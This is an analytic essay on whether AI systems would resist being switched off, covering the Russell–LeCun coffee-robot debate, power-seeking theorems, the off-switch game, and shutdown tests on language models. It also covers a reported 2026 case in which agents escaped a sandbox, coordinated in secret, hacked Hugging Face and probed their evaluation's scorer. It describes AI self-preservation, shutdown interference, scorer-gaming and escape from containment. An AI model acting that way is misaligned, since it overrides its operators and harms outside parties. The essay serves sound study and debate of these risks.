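But suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach its switch. This takes one step and carries no penalty, because the engineers were thinking about injuries. Locking the door yields 0.95 against 0.9 for going straight, so the robot locks it. The engineers can add a penalty for locking doors, but then someone has to anticipate the next trick. LeCun expects engineers to keep up with these tricks, and Russell does not.

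### LeCun's answers

Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell. LeCun accurately summarized the argument as the claim that a robot will develop self-preservation "as an instrumental sub-goal," and gave five numbered answers. He added another later in the thread.

| LeCun's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off. | Defense |
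| 2. Only "unbelievably stupid" people would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. | Change of ground, to safe objectives |
| 3. Only incompetent people would leave out a way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behavior appears. | Change of ground, to safe objectives |
| 4. Physics limits every machine, and its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. | Change of ground, to stopping it by force |
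| 5. A second machine designed only to neutralize the first will win, given similar computing resources. | Change of ground, to stopping it by force |
| Later: Instrumental subgoals drive behavior much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. | Defense |

LeCun's answer about the delivered coffee concedes more than he seems to have noticed. If the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears on delivery, the robot had one until then, and neither evolution nor an engineer put it there. The answer also doesn't help a human whom the robot disables before delivery. And some jobs, like that of Olds's stock trader, never end. If a robot earned one cup at every step forever, with the same discount, its future reward would be worth 20. Facing a single 0.1 chance of being switched off, it would get 18 by carrying on and 19 by disabling the human first. The penalty would then have to exceed 1, which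 is twenty times as much as for the single cup.

The two answers about safeguards are compatible with the idea that a machine with a badly designed objective might well develop subgoals such as protecting itself. "It's not that I don't understand it," LeCun wrote, but he thought instrumental convergence would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them objectives with no safeguards.

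This reply would reassure someone who worried only about subgoals, provided the safeguards worked. But it doesn't support the article's argument that a machine would have no such tendency because it never evolved. The machine's safety now depends on its engineers. LeCun didn't say that he had changed his argument. He told Russell that arguing about emotions of survival was "completely missing the point," and compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people.

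LeCun had suggested in 2016, in a post he marked as unserious, that a second machine could destroy a dangerous one. By 2019 the idea was fifth on a serious list. He supported it by saying that specialized machines always beat general ones. That describes chess programs well, but destroying a superintelligent opponent may not be a narrow task like chess, because the opponent can choose where and how to fight. The defending machine would also need a safe objective of its own. Russell called Zador's similar proposal "frankly terrifying."

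Only LeCun's claim that instrumental subgoals are weak directly answers Russell's argument. His evidence was that non-social animals such as orangutans do not dominate others. If power is useful for almost any goal, one might expect an animal as clever as an orangutan to seek it.

The coffee robot example suggests a different explanation. The strength of the robot's reason to stay on depends on how much staying on adds to the expected coffee, which was 0.05 in one case and 1 in another. An orangutan that feeds alone in the trees would gain little by dominating others, so Russell should also expect it to be indifferent to power. LeCun also relies elsewhere in the thread on subgoals strong enough to govern people. He says laws make "don't steal" an instrumental subgoal because people want to avoid punishment. He could answer, perhaps rightly, that people steal anyway and that engineers will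 control machines more easily because they can edit a machine's objective directly, but that answer would again rely on the engineers.

Neither Russell nor anyone else in the thread replied to LeCun's claim about weak subgoals, which was his most relevant answer.

### Zador's objection and Russell's narrower claim

Zador disputed the word "optimal," arguing that killing everyone would almost never be a robot's best plan. A robot that is not omnipotent would take a considerable risk by killing people, since they may retaliate or may already have built protector robots. An omnipotent robot would have countless other ways to survive, such as "an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch."

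Zador is right that Russell's result is fragile, and he gives a good reason to expect less killing. If disabling the human brings even a 6 percent chance that other people destroy the robot before it gets the coffee, the value of that plan falls from 0.95 to about 0.89, below the value of going straight for the coffee. But Zador's alternative, the force field, still yields 0.95 if it takes one step and provokes nobody. Russell replied that a robot that prevents anyone from ever switching it off is "one of the things we are trying to avoid."

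Russell also said in this exchange that he had "simply pointed out" that switching off the human is optimal "in the MDP as I defined it." In Vanity Fair he had said that the concern applied to any goal whatsoever. Further down the thread he described it as applying to any system that optimizes a fixed, known objective, which he thought covered nearly all current AI but which leaves out the machines he wants people to build, ones that are uncertain about their objective. By the standard applied to LeCun, Russell had revised his argument without announcing it. In his October 2019 magazine article, he still wrote that capable machines would pursue survival as a subgoal of whatever objective they have, but the article came from a book that he had finished before the debate.

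LeCun denied that the concern applied to the AI of 2019. He said engineers trained those systems in advance and the systems then did their tasks without reference to any objective, so they could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned. He added that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could invent new strategies in the real world, and that until someone did, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels." This was a fair description of most systems in use then, but it was also an objection about when the concern would apply.

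### Where the thread ended up

In Bengio's summary of the exchange, LeCun and Zador said that people would be stupid to build dominance instincts into AI, and Russell replied that dangerous behavior can arise without them, from imperfect objectives and the subgoals they create. LeCun and Zador then said that people would be stupid not to program in protective laws, and Russell doubted that anyone could write laws without a gap that a powerful machine could exploit. Bengio concluded that the disagreement "boils down to whether we can handle the value misalignment problem." He thought it was reasonable to hope that people could handle it, but not clear that they could. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not.

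Zador agreed with much of this, including that aligning a machine's values is important and "not a solved problem." He still thought killer robots were a distraction from more serious issues. His agreement is the clearest sign that the skeptics accepted some of their critics' points, but the article he had just published doesn't mention it.

LeCun commented on the summary that societies have long used laws to set objectives for superhuman entities such as corporations, and that his defensive AI systems would resemble police rather than an army, with authority only over other AI systems. He did not object to Bengio's account of how the discussion had moved away from dominance.

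Shortly before those comments, LeCun wrote, "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." That fits badly with his claim a little earlier in the thread that society's occasional failure to align corporations and governments was a more immediate existential threat than AI, since nobody designs a corporation to threaten humanity. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, arguing that fossil-fuel companies pursued profit, a fixed objective, and outmaneuvered everyone else. LeCun didn't answer the example.

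Near the end, LeCun listed points on which he thought he and Russell might agree. Nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives, and must do so whenever bad effects appear. There should also be an easy way to train the finer points, as people educate children. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could modify. He did not mention testosterone or natural selection in the list. He later developed the idea of trainable safeguards into a proposed design.

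Bengio, who became much more worried about AI a few years later, was already less comfortable than LeCun with relying on correcting mistakes as they appear. He observed that as agents become more powerful, they can exploit gaps in the rules more easily, and each gap leads to more damage. Once people notice a bad objective, they therefore have little time to correct it before it causes harm.

### A stronger version of LeCun's reply

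A month later, *Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tried to develop the defense that LeCun had only sketched. It imagines two robots. The "Javan Roomba" is a vacuum cleaner with a cup holder. Its programmers have settled nearly everything in advance, including whose coffee to fetch, though they might leave a question or two to training, such as how close it needs to get. This robot might scald someone's ankle, but it can't consider plotting. The "Promethean Servant" can carry out requests it wasn't prepared for. It has to work out that the coffee should be liquid, that it shouldn't go by way of Timbuktu, and that downloading a photograph of a cup doesn't count.

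According to the essay, Russell's example is persuasive because readers think of both robots at once. The mathematics describes something as simple as the Roomba, while the phrase "fetch the coffee" suggests the Servant. But if the Servant gets all the unstated conditions right, it is unclear why it would count a trip on which it kills someone as a success. A machine general enough to be dangerous might therefore have some safeguards that no one had to add.

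This argument is stronger than anything LeCun said about safeguards in the thread, because it explains why a sensible objective might be easier to build than it looks. One commenter replied that the Servant's objective is to satisfy requests, not to fetch coffee. It would fetch the coffee well, but however well it understood coffee or people, it might still discover that it could satisfy more requests by breeding creatures that make very easy ones.

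Another commenter compared LeCun to someone who has a proof that typing random characters into a computer will probably make it explode, but who says nobody would be dumb enough to type at random and goes back to typing his next paper. The commenter's point was that this person should first find out which text causes the explosion. A third participant replied that LeCun probably thinks the keyboard is safe apart from "a narrow band of dumb queries." That is a fair account of the disagreement, which then depends on what proportion of the objectives someone might give a machine would make seeking power worthwhile.

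### How many objectives reward power?

Alexander Turner, then a graduate student, was trying to prove a theorem about power-seeking when the debate took place. He later called the debate badly confused. He thought the participants should have fixed an environment, stated their uncertainty about the machine's objective, and asked how probable it was that seeking power would be optimal. Russell had instead reasoned from a single imaginary kitchen in which power is useful, and LeCun and Zador from animals for which it mostly isn't. Turner often sided with Russell and Bengio, though he credited the article with one good question: since people choose the objective, why must they choose one that rewards power? He did not think anyone had changed their mind significantly.

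He published his theorems in 2021 in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, written with four colleagues. In a simplified version, a robot can go left or right. If it goes left, someone switches it off, and that is the only possible ending. If it goes right, it stays on and can bring about any one of three other endings. If the ending its objective ranks highest is picked at random from the four, the robot goes right three times out of four. This is because most of the endings its objective could rank highest require it to be running, not because it has a survival instinct.

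The theorems extend this to a large class of MDPs. In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have those symmetries. This supports Russell's main contention that power-seeking needs no inherited drive, but only for "most goals" in environments with those symmetries, rather than for "any goal" as he wrote.

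LeCun could answer that engineers don't pick objectives at random. The theorems count possible objectives, but they don't show which ones a competent team would choose, or how often a team that tried to choose a safe one would fail. They also describe agents that act optimally, and trained systems may not. Turner himself now considers it a misconception to treat a reward function as the goal of the system trained with it.

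Philosophers have questioned how much danger follows even if the mathematics is sound. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found biases toward leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and having more choices later. He did not find a general bias toward acquiring resources or improving oneself, which are also on Nick Bostrom's list of convergent aims. He concluded that the biases he did find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, David Thorstad argues that there are several problems with using the leading theorems to predict that artificial agents will disempower humanity.

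A skeptic could make good use of this work, which accepts that a tendency can arise without evolution and examines whether it is strong enough to matter. LeCun's remark about weak subgoals was a first step toward this argument, and Gallow's paper would have supported it better than the orangutan example does.

### The argument after 2019

In 2023 LeCun posted that humans would remain the "apex species" even when machines became more intelligent. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he said that the debate about existential risk wrongly equates intelligence with dominance, and that the urge to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence." In the reported remarks, he used the orangutan example again but did not mention Russell's point about subgoals.

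This case has all four kinds of evidence for a restatement. Russell had published a specific rebuttal, LeCun had quoted it and argued with Russell, LeCun could have mentioned it in the later post, and the full text survives. LeCun also misdescribed the opposing view, since Russell had told him in 2019 that the behaviors in question "have nothing to do with putting in emotions of survival, power, domination, etc."

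In one sentence, LeCun goes beyond the old claim and makes a promise about engineering: "We will design AI to be like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member." The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an assistant who doesn't want the boss's job may still hide a problem from the boss so that a project goes ahead, and the coffee robot behaves the same way.

LeCun made the same case to the Financial Times that year. In the quotations CoinGeek reprinted, he said that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. For machines as intelligent as people, he proposed encoding "moral character." A short blog commentary, *AI, domination, and moral character*, accepted his point about intelligence but called the moral character proposal "laughable," given how easily people get around the safeguards on language models. The quotations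 are only excerpts from the interview, so they show that he repeated the argument, but he may have said more.

LeCun had publicly answered Russell in 2019 and didn't have to repeat the whole exchange for every later audience. But his 2019 answer was mostly that engineers would install safeguards. In 2023 he told readers that dominance comes from evolution, the claim he had defended least, and they had no reason to suspect that the dispute had moved beyond it.

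In a longer interview with TIME in January 2024, LeCun moved from one argument to the other. Asked why he found existential risk "preposterous," he began with the "fallacy" that an intelligent system will want to take control. The interviewer objected that people with an urge to dominate do end up in power. LeCun replied that evolution had hardwired the drive into a social species, and that orangutans lack it because it is "completely useless to them." This is nearly the critics' position. If a drive for power depends on whether power is useful, then a machine's drive would depend on whether power helps with its task, and the fact that the machine didn't evolve doesn't settle that.

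The interviewer asked instead about a human who deliberately programs an AI to dominate. LeCun answered, "it's my good AI against your bad AI," and compared the good AI to police or armies. When the interviewer pointed out that police have a monopoly on force, which they would not have if AI were freely available, LeCun turned to guardrails and a long, gradual design process. Nobody mentioned subgoals, so the interview isn't evidence that he avoided them. He did say that people would not build in any "intrinsic" goal to dominate, which does not rule out an instrumental one.

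LeCun's later statements mostly concern design and control. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a 2025 talk, reports that he advocated built-in guardrails and compared the risk to that of flying. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), James Manyika, a Google executive, asks him about science rather than safety, and LeCun returns to the staff analogy. He describes future AI as a staff of diligent research assistants who may be better than we are at research, but says "we will still be their boss."

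By autumn 2026 LeCun was putting more weight on what current systems cannot do. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he said in a September lecture in Paris that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul in October that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He added that AI advances gradually, and that with proper safety standards developing it is safer than building jets. His remark about smartness is compatible with the dominance argument, because a machine might lack both the wish and the ability to take control. But it is reassuring only about present systems, and LeCun expects machines to become as intelligent as humans in every domain.

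By then LeCun was answering questions about real incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." OpenAI had meant to confine them to sandboxes, or isolated test environments, which LeCun described as "leaky and horribly designed." He called such incidents "totally preventable."

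If he is right about the agents, they broke into a company while carrying out a task, without any desire for power. That fits both his view that machines have no urge to dominate and Russell's view that they don't need one to do harm. It is harder to reconcile with his 2019 answer that only incompetent people would leave out the safeguards, because he now says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He can still reply that the damage was limited and that engineers can fix a sandbox.

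## Did the claim that we can switch it off survive its critics?

LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes belongs to an older dispute about whether people can stop a dangerous machine once it is running. Alan Turing raised the idea of an off switch in his 1951 radio address, but not as a reassurance. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes him as saying that even if people kept the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled." Later speakers stated as fact that people could keep control this way, which Turing had only supposed.

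### Three claims in one

People who say "just switch it off" may mean any of three things.

- The machine will not resist, because it has no motive to.
- The machine cannot resist, because people control its power, its hardware and its access to the world.
- People will notice the danger in time to act.

The argument depends on the claim about noticing and at least one of the other two. A machine that would accept a shutdown can still do a lot of damage before anyone notices a problem, and an early warning doesn't help if nobody can reach the switch.

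Skeptics have made different claims at different times. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a September 2015 interview with Facebook's artificial intelligence expert, presumably LeCun, for the view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, was asked about an AI that might wipe out humanity. He replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought they would then turn the computers off. In 2018 Pinker claimed that without human help, an AI would be an "impotent brain in a vat."

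By June 2023, LeCun was pointing to an earlier safeguard, testing before release. According to Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023), he said people are "not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they have not thoroughly tested in sandboxes and virtual environments.

The claims differ, so a skeptic can still use one after a critic has refuted another. Russell's remark that a superintelligence will have thought of the off switch concerns both its motive and its ability to resist being switched off, but has little bearing on whether people would notice a weaker system misbehaving.

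### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues studied the question of motive with a small mathematical game. A robot considering an action can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off. It can also tell the human its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or press the off switch. The robot aims to produce as much value for the human as possible, but it isn't sure what the action is worth to her.

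Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to clear out the attic. With probability 0.6 the boxes hold junk, and clearing them out gains the owner 10. With probability 0.4 they hold her late father's letters, and she loses 20. Clearing the attic without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks, and she knows what is in the boxes, she lets it go ahead only when they hold junk, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. So the robot does best to ask, and it has no reason to tamper with its off switch, because if she pressed it, the robot would learn that its plan was a bad one.

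Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad.

The result changes when the robot is certain and the human is fallible. Suppose the robot is certain that the boxes hold junk, but its owner wrongly stops it one time in ten. Asking is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so the robot clears the attic without asking. The table shows what happens between these cases if she makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whether by stopping the robot when she should let it act or by letting it act when she should stop it.

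| Robot's confidence that the boxes hold junk | Act at once | Switch itself off | Ask and wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 4.6 | Ask |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 7.9 | Ask |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 8.9 | Act |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 9 | Act |

With these numbers, the robot stops asking once it is about 95 percent sure. A robot that keeps learning about its owner may therefore lose its reason to consult her, unless her judgment improves too. Sometimes that would be good. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool should hide its off switch.

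For a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, they derive the size of the incentive to ask:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of that estimate, a measure of the robot's uncertainty. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. E[π′] measures how much more likely she is, on average, to approve an action as its value to her rises. The robot defers when Δ is positive, which requires enough uncertainty about what she wants, and enough confidence that her decisions reflect it, to outweigh the expected loss from letting her overrule the robot.

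### What the game supports

The game counts against the claim that a machine will resist being switched off only if someone gives it an instinct for self-preservation. The robot in the attic has no such instinct. It bypasses its owner because it is sure of its objective and she, like everyone, sometimes makes mistakes.

"The Off-Switch Game" also gives skeptics a reason why a machine might leave its off switch alone. LeCun could say that this is what he expected engineers to come up with. But the robot defers because its designers made it uncertain in the right way about what the human wants, and the game assumes that they had already done the hardest part, which was giving it the aim of serving the human. The result doesn't cover a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee.

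The human's decision must also carry information. If she pressed the switch at random, asking her would never be better than both acting without asking and switching off. In the attic example, where the robot is 60 percent confident, asking remains the best choice until the owner is wrong about 43 percent of the time. She would probably be wrong less often than that about boxes in an attic, but if the robot proposed a change to the banking system that no human can follow, her answer might be little better than a coin toss.

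Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They model a single decision in which the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act. A robot that is too uncertain also gets little done, and this problem grows as it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes their result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality.

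In an earlier proposal, from 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to make a machine indifferent to the switch by adjusting its objective. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best produced a robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off, which isn't what most people want. Neither approach shows that people would win against a machine that did resist.

### Shutdown tests on language models

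Developers did not build today's chatbots to play the off-switch game, so researchers have tested directly whether the chatbots accept a shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave language models a series of simple math problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers also told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

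Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down, without being told which took priority. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown did, the interference disappeared in the models they tried, including o3.

Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), covered newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. It reports that in some conditions models interfered with shutdown in as many as 97 percent of runs, despite instructions not to. The rates varied widely with how clear and forceful the instruction was, so ambiguity, as critics had objected, explained much of the original result. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when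 it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions meant to take priority over others.

Ambiguity explains this behavior well, but the explanation is only partly reassuring. An unfinished task is enough to make a model interfere with a shutdown, even though it has no will to live, as with Russell's coffee robot. A skeptic can fairly answer that better wording fixed much of the problem, which is how engineering usually goes. But some users will word their instructions carelessly, and an off switch that depends on careful wording may then fail.

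The tests are no evidence that people can't stop such a model, since the researchers could have turned off the computer at any time. The rates are also from 2025 models, and later models' rates may be higher or lower.

### Chances to intervene

The off switch is only the last chance to stop a dangerous machine, and some skeptics put more trust in the earlier ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this view as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it get access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to shut it down. They could choose differently at each checkpoint. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof computer is "don't build one," which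 relies on the first checkpoint.

The longest version that Swoboda and colleagues discuss comes from a 2023 article in the magazine *Noema* by Blake Richards and three co-authors. They argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and computer chips, just as people need plants for oxygen, and so would try to preserve humanity. They added that it would depend on people until machines ran the whole economy, and that people would have many opportunities to reconsider before then.

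Swoboda and colleagues separate the checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after, and they have little hope for the later ones. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and break into networks. It might also keep copies of itself in many places, or become so integrated into power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

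These replies follow almost directly from the definition of superintelligence, since a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at keeping itself running. A skeptic who doubts that anyone will build such a machine can accept the whole analysis without changing their mind. The replies are also weaker for a system that is very good at breaking into computers but isn't a superintelligence, and people are likely to encounter that kind of system first.

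Another reply is that the people threatened by an AI may not be the ones who can switch it off. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (October 2025), an interviewer asked whether humans could unplug a superintelligence that got out of hand. The guest said no, and compared the idea to unplugging a heat-seeking missile that someone has fired at your airplane. The target is in danger because it can't reach the switch and whoever fired the missile doesn't want to press it, not because the missile outwits anyone. That is a real problem for people threatened by someone else's AI, but it doesn't show that the owner of a machine would lose control of it.

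Swoboda and colleagues find the earliest checkpoint more promising, but it would require people to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous. They might fail to, because new abilities have appeared in models without much warning, and the tools for looking inside a model can give plausible but false explanations. Rival companies would then have to agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

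Another problem is that the argument shows, at best, that humanity can prevent a catastrophe, not that it will. Anyone at a party can take a drunk friend's car keys, but people still drive home drunk. To be reassuring, the argument needs evidence that companies and governments tend to use such chances.

Researchers have proposed precautions such as an air gap, which keeps an AI system physically disconnected from outside networks. Gregory Stock, a biophysicist, rejects the doomsday scenarios but doesn't expect companies to take these precautions. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his book published by Live Science, Stock (2026) writes that such measures "will obviously never happen" because companies want to bring AI into important processes as quickly as they can. He is calm because he thinks an advanced AI would find people too useful to get rid of.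 His position shows that a skeptic's case doesn't have to rely on an off switch, though it then depends on what goals the AI would have.

### The Hugging Face incident

An accident in July 2026 gave the two sides a case to argue about. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents that it meant to keep isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

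The dates matter for the claim that people will notice. The attack ran from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and then acted to contain them.

People did notice, as Schmidt had said they would, but the victim noticed first. The company that could have switched the system off learned that it should have done so only a week after the attack ended. That delay was tolerable in this case, but it would not be for a system that could do irreparable harm in three days.

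The incident is more favorable to the claim that people keep control of the hardware. OpenAI could act once it knew what had happened, and Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause is also better evidence for the checkpoints argument than anything available when Swoboda and colleagues wrote, although it involved one company reacting to its own accident. The break-in doesn't show how the agents would have responded to an attempted shutdown during the attack.

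### Is a leaky sandbox an answer?

LeCun answered in *Fortune* that the agents had followed their instructions and the sandboxes had failed. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes him as blaming poor human oversight and system design.

LeCun's answer partly defends the off-switch argument. If a better sandbox would have held, the incident shows that OpenAI did not contain such agents, not that people cannot. Few people conclude from preventable plane crashes that flying is hopeless, and airlines have learned a great deal from them.

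But his reassurance in 2023 was that people would not be stupid enough to release powerful systems without testing them thoroughly in sandboxes. It is as if an engineer promised a town that nobody would open a bridge before testing it, and then the test rig fell on a neighbor's house. She says the rig was horribly designed and the accident was totally preventable. She may be right, and her promise still holds, but the town was relying on the test being competent and has learned that it can't take that for granted.

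LeCun's position remained literally consistent with his 2023 claim, because OpenAI was testing these agents and had not released them. But he gave up the claim's broader point when he said that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. A company that cannot keep its systems inside a sandbox cannot safely find out what they do. This report counts his response as a revision, although he did not present it as a change of view. He still thinks that people can keep AI under control, but the claim now applies only to competent people, and by his own account many of those building the most advanced systems are not competent at containment.

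He could say that poor containment doesn't matter yet, because the systems are too limited to threaten humanity. That would fit his other remarks that autumn. It would also mean that he was unconcerned mainly because current AI is weak, rather than because we can switch it off.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave a similar diagnosis, telling CNBC that OpenAI's management was responsible for the hack and not a group of agents, according to *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, a column in Argentina's Perfil. By the column's account, LeCun concluded that there was nothing to fear, and Bessent that companies must answer for what happens. Blaming the managers doesn't settle whether to worry, because they are part of the system that has to work.

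Nate Soares, who had met the same reliance on human competence many times, described it at a public debate that March. People used to assure him, he said, that "no one would ever be dumb enough" to put a dangerous AI on the internet. (The transcript credits the remark to Schmidt, who was on the same panel, but the surrounding argument is plainly Soares's.)

Geoffrey Hinton's disagreement with LeCun is partly about whether people will get to learn from their mistakes. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reports his comments that an incident like this one "used to be the domain of science fiction" and that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance." LeCun's comparison with other engineering works well for accidents that leave people able to build a better sandbox afterward. The Hugging Face incident was one of those, so both men can cite it,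 LeCun as a fault to fix and Hinton as a warning about a later failure that nobody will be able to fix.

### Other skeptics after July

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk asked him why the Hugging Face incident didn't alarm him. Kaplan first separated the incident from the question of extinction. He put that risk "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow," called it made-up, and blamed science fiction for its popularity. He said biological warfare and possibly nuclear war are real existential risks.

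He was right to separate the two, because breaking into a company falls far short of ending humanity. But the comparison with aliens is weak, because nobody has observed aliens, whereas Mounk had just described agents that escaped a sandbox and coordinated with one another. A stronger answer would explain what would prevent a much worse event, such as the agents' limited abilities, human control of the hardware or the speed of human response.

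According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's fear that AI may soon exceed human control. He said that Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction was not based on research, and that a number does not become scientific just because a scientist says it. His criticism of the number is fair, and Hinton himself says he offers such figures to convey that the risk is serious. But the criticism does not settle whether companies can contain their agents.

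The newspaper also reports that some people in the industry call the incident an omen, while others accuse the critics of attributing human qualities to software that follows instructions. The second group has a point about language. Words like "rogue" and "escape" suggest that the system resented being confined, but METR's account describes something closer to a student looking for the marking scheme. Their point weakens the idea of a machine rebellion, but it doesn't make the break-in less serious.

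### Schmidt moves from people to machines

Schmidt has changed his position more than LeCun has. In 2016 he expected people to notice a dangerous AI and turn off the computers. By 2023, as Swoboda and colleagues note, he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

Schmidt returned to the question of control on March 17, 2026, at a debate that Neil deGrasse Tyson moderated. The transcript is among the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026). Schmidt said there was "plenty of evidence" that people could contain a superintelligence if one appeared, but he did not say what it was. He expected "AI that controls AI," a hope he shares with LeCun, who proposed defensive machines in 2019. He also said people should stop and regulate the technology if it doesn't reflect human values, and that humanity would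 have to decide what to allow once systems began to improve themselves.

Between 2016 and 2026, the argument shifted from relying on humans to notice problems and switch the AI off to relying on other machines, backed by governments, for much of the control. The new position may be better, since software can watch thousands of agents at once and people can't. But it reopens the question of whether the controlling machine would itself accept a shutdown.

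Schmidt was also more candid about testing than LeCun had been in 2023. He told the panel that "you can't test for everything," and that companies correct problems quickly after they release a model. Soares answered that this approach is fine while the systems are "a lot dumber than the humans" but fails if companies keep making them smarter. Neither man disputed that some faults appear only after release, so their disagreement was about how bad the worst of those faults could be.

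### Did Tyson give up "unplug it"?

Recorded statements by Tyson, an astrophysicist and television presenter, show that he changed his mind, but not quite in the way some accounts describe. Those accounts say he abandoned the argument that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI.

Tyson began as a fairly relaxed skeptic. InformationWeek's *DOS Won’t Hunt* describes a conference keynote in which he accepted the need for checks and balances but dismissed the idea of AI overlords dominating the world. Later, on a podcast with the comedian Hasan Minhaj, he said he didn't think artificial general intelligence was "in the offing" and didn't see why people would value it. "We're in charge," he said, or "at least we still tell ourselves that." The Telegraph India's *ChatGPT can’t brew coffee, says Neil deGrasse Tyson* also reports that he worried about bad actors and had no objection to guardrails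 and checkpoints. His doubts about whether anyone will build such a machine, and his worries about who might misuse it, don't depend on being able to switch it off.

At the end of the March 2026 debate, Tyson sided with Soares, who had argued for a treaty against building superintelligence. Tyson wanted other AI development to continue, for uses such as new medicines and driving directions. But he said of AI that surpasses human intelligence, "that branch of AI is lethal," and "No one should build it." He thought every country should agree to this by treaty.

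Tyson gave the Cold War as his reason, recalling that each side came to see that a nuclear launch would kill everyone, and that this led them to negotiate. He had recently interviewed Hinton on his podcast, in an episode that The Singju Post (2026) dates to February 28, and on stage he mentioned the interview. Hinton or Soares may well have influenced him, but in his closing remarks he credited neither with changing his mind, and he did not mention switching anything off. The evidence supports the claim that Tyson now takes the danger seriously, but not the claim that a rebuttal of the off-switch argument persuaded him.

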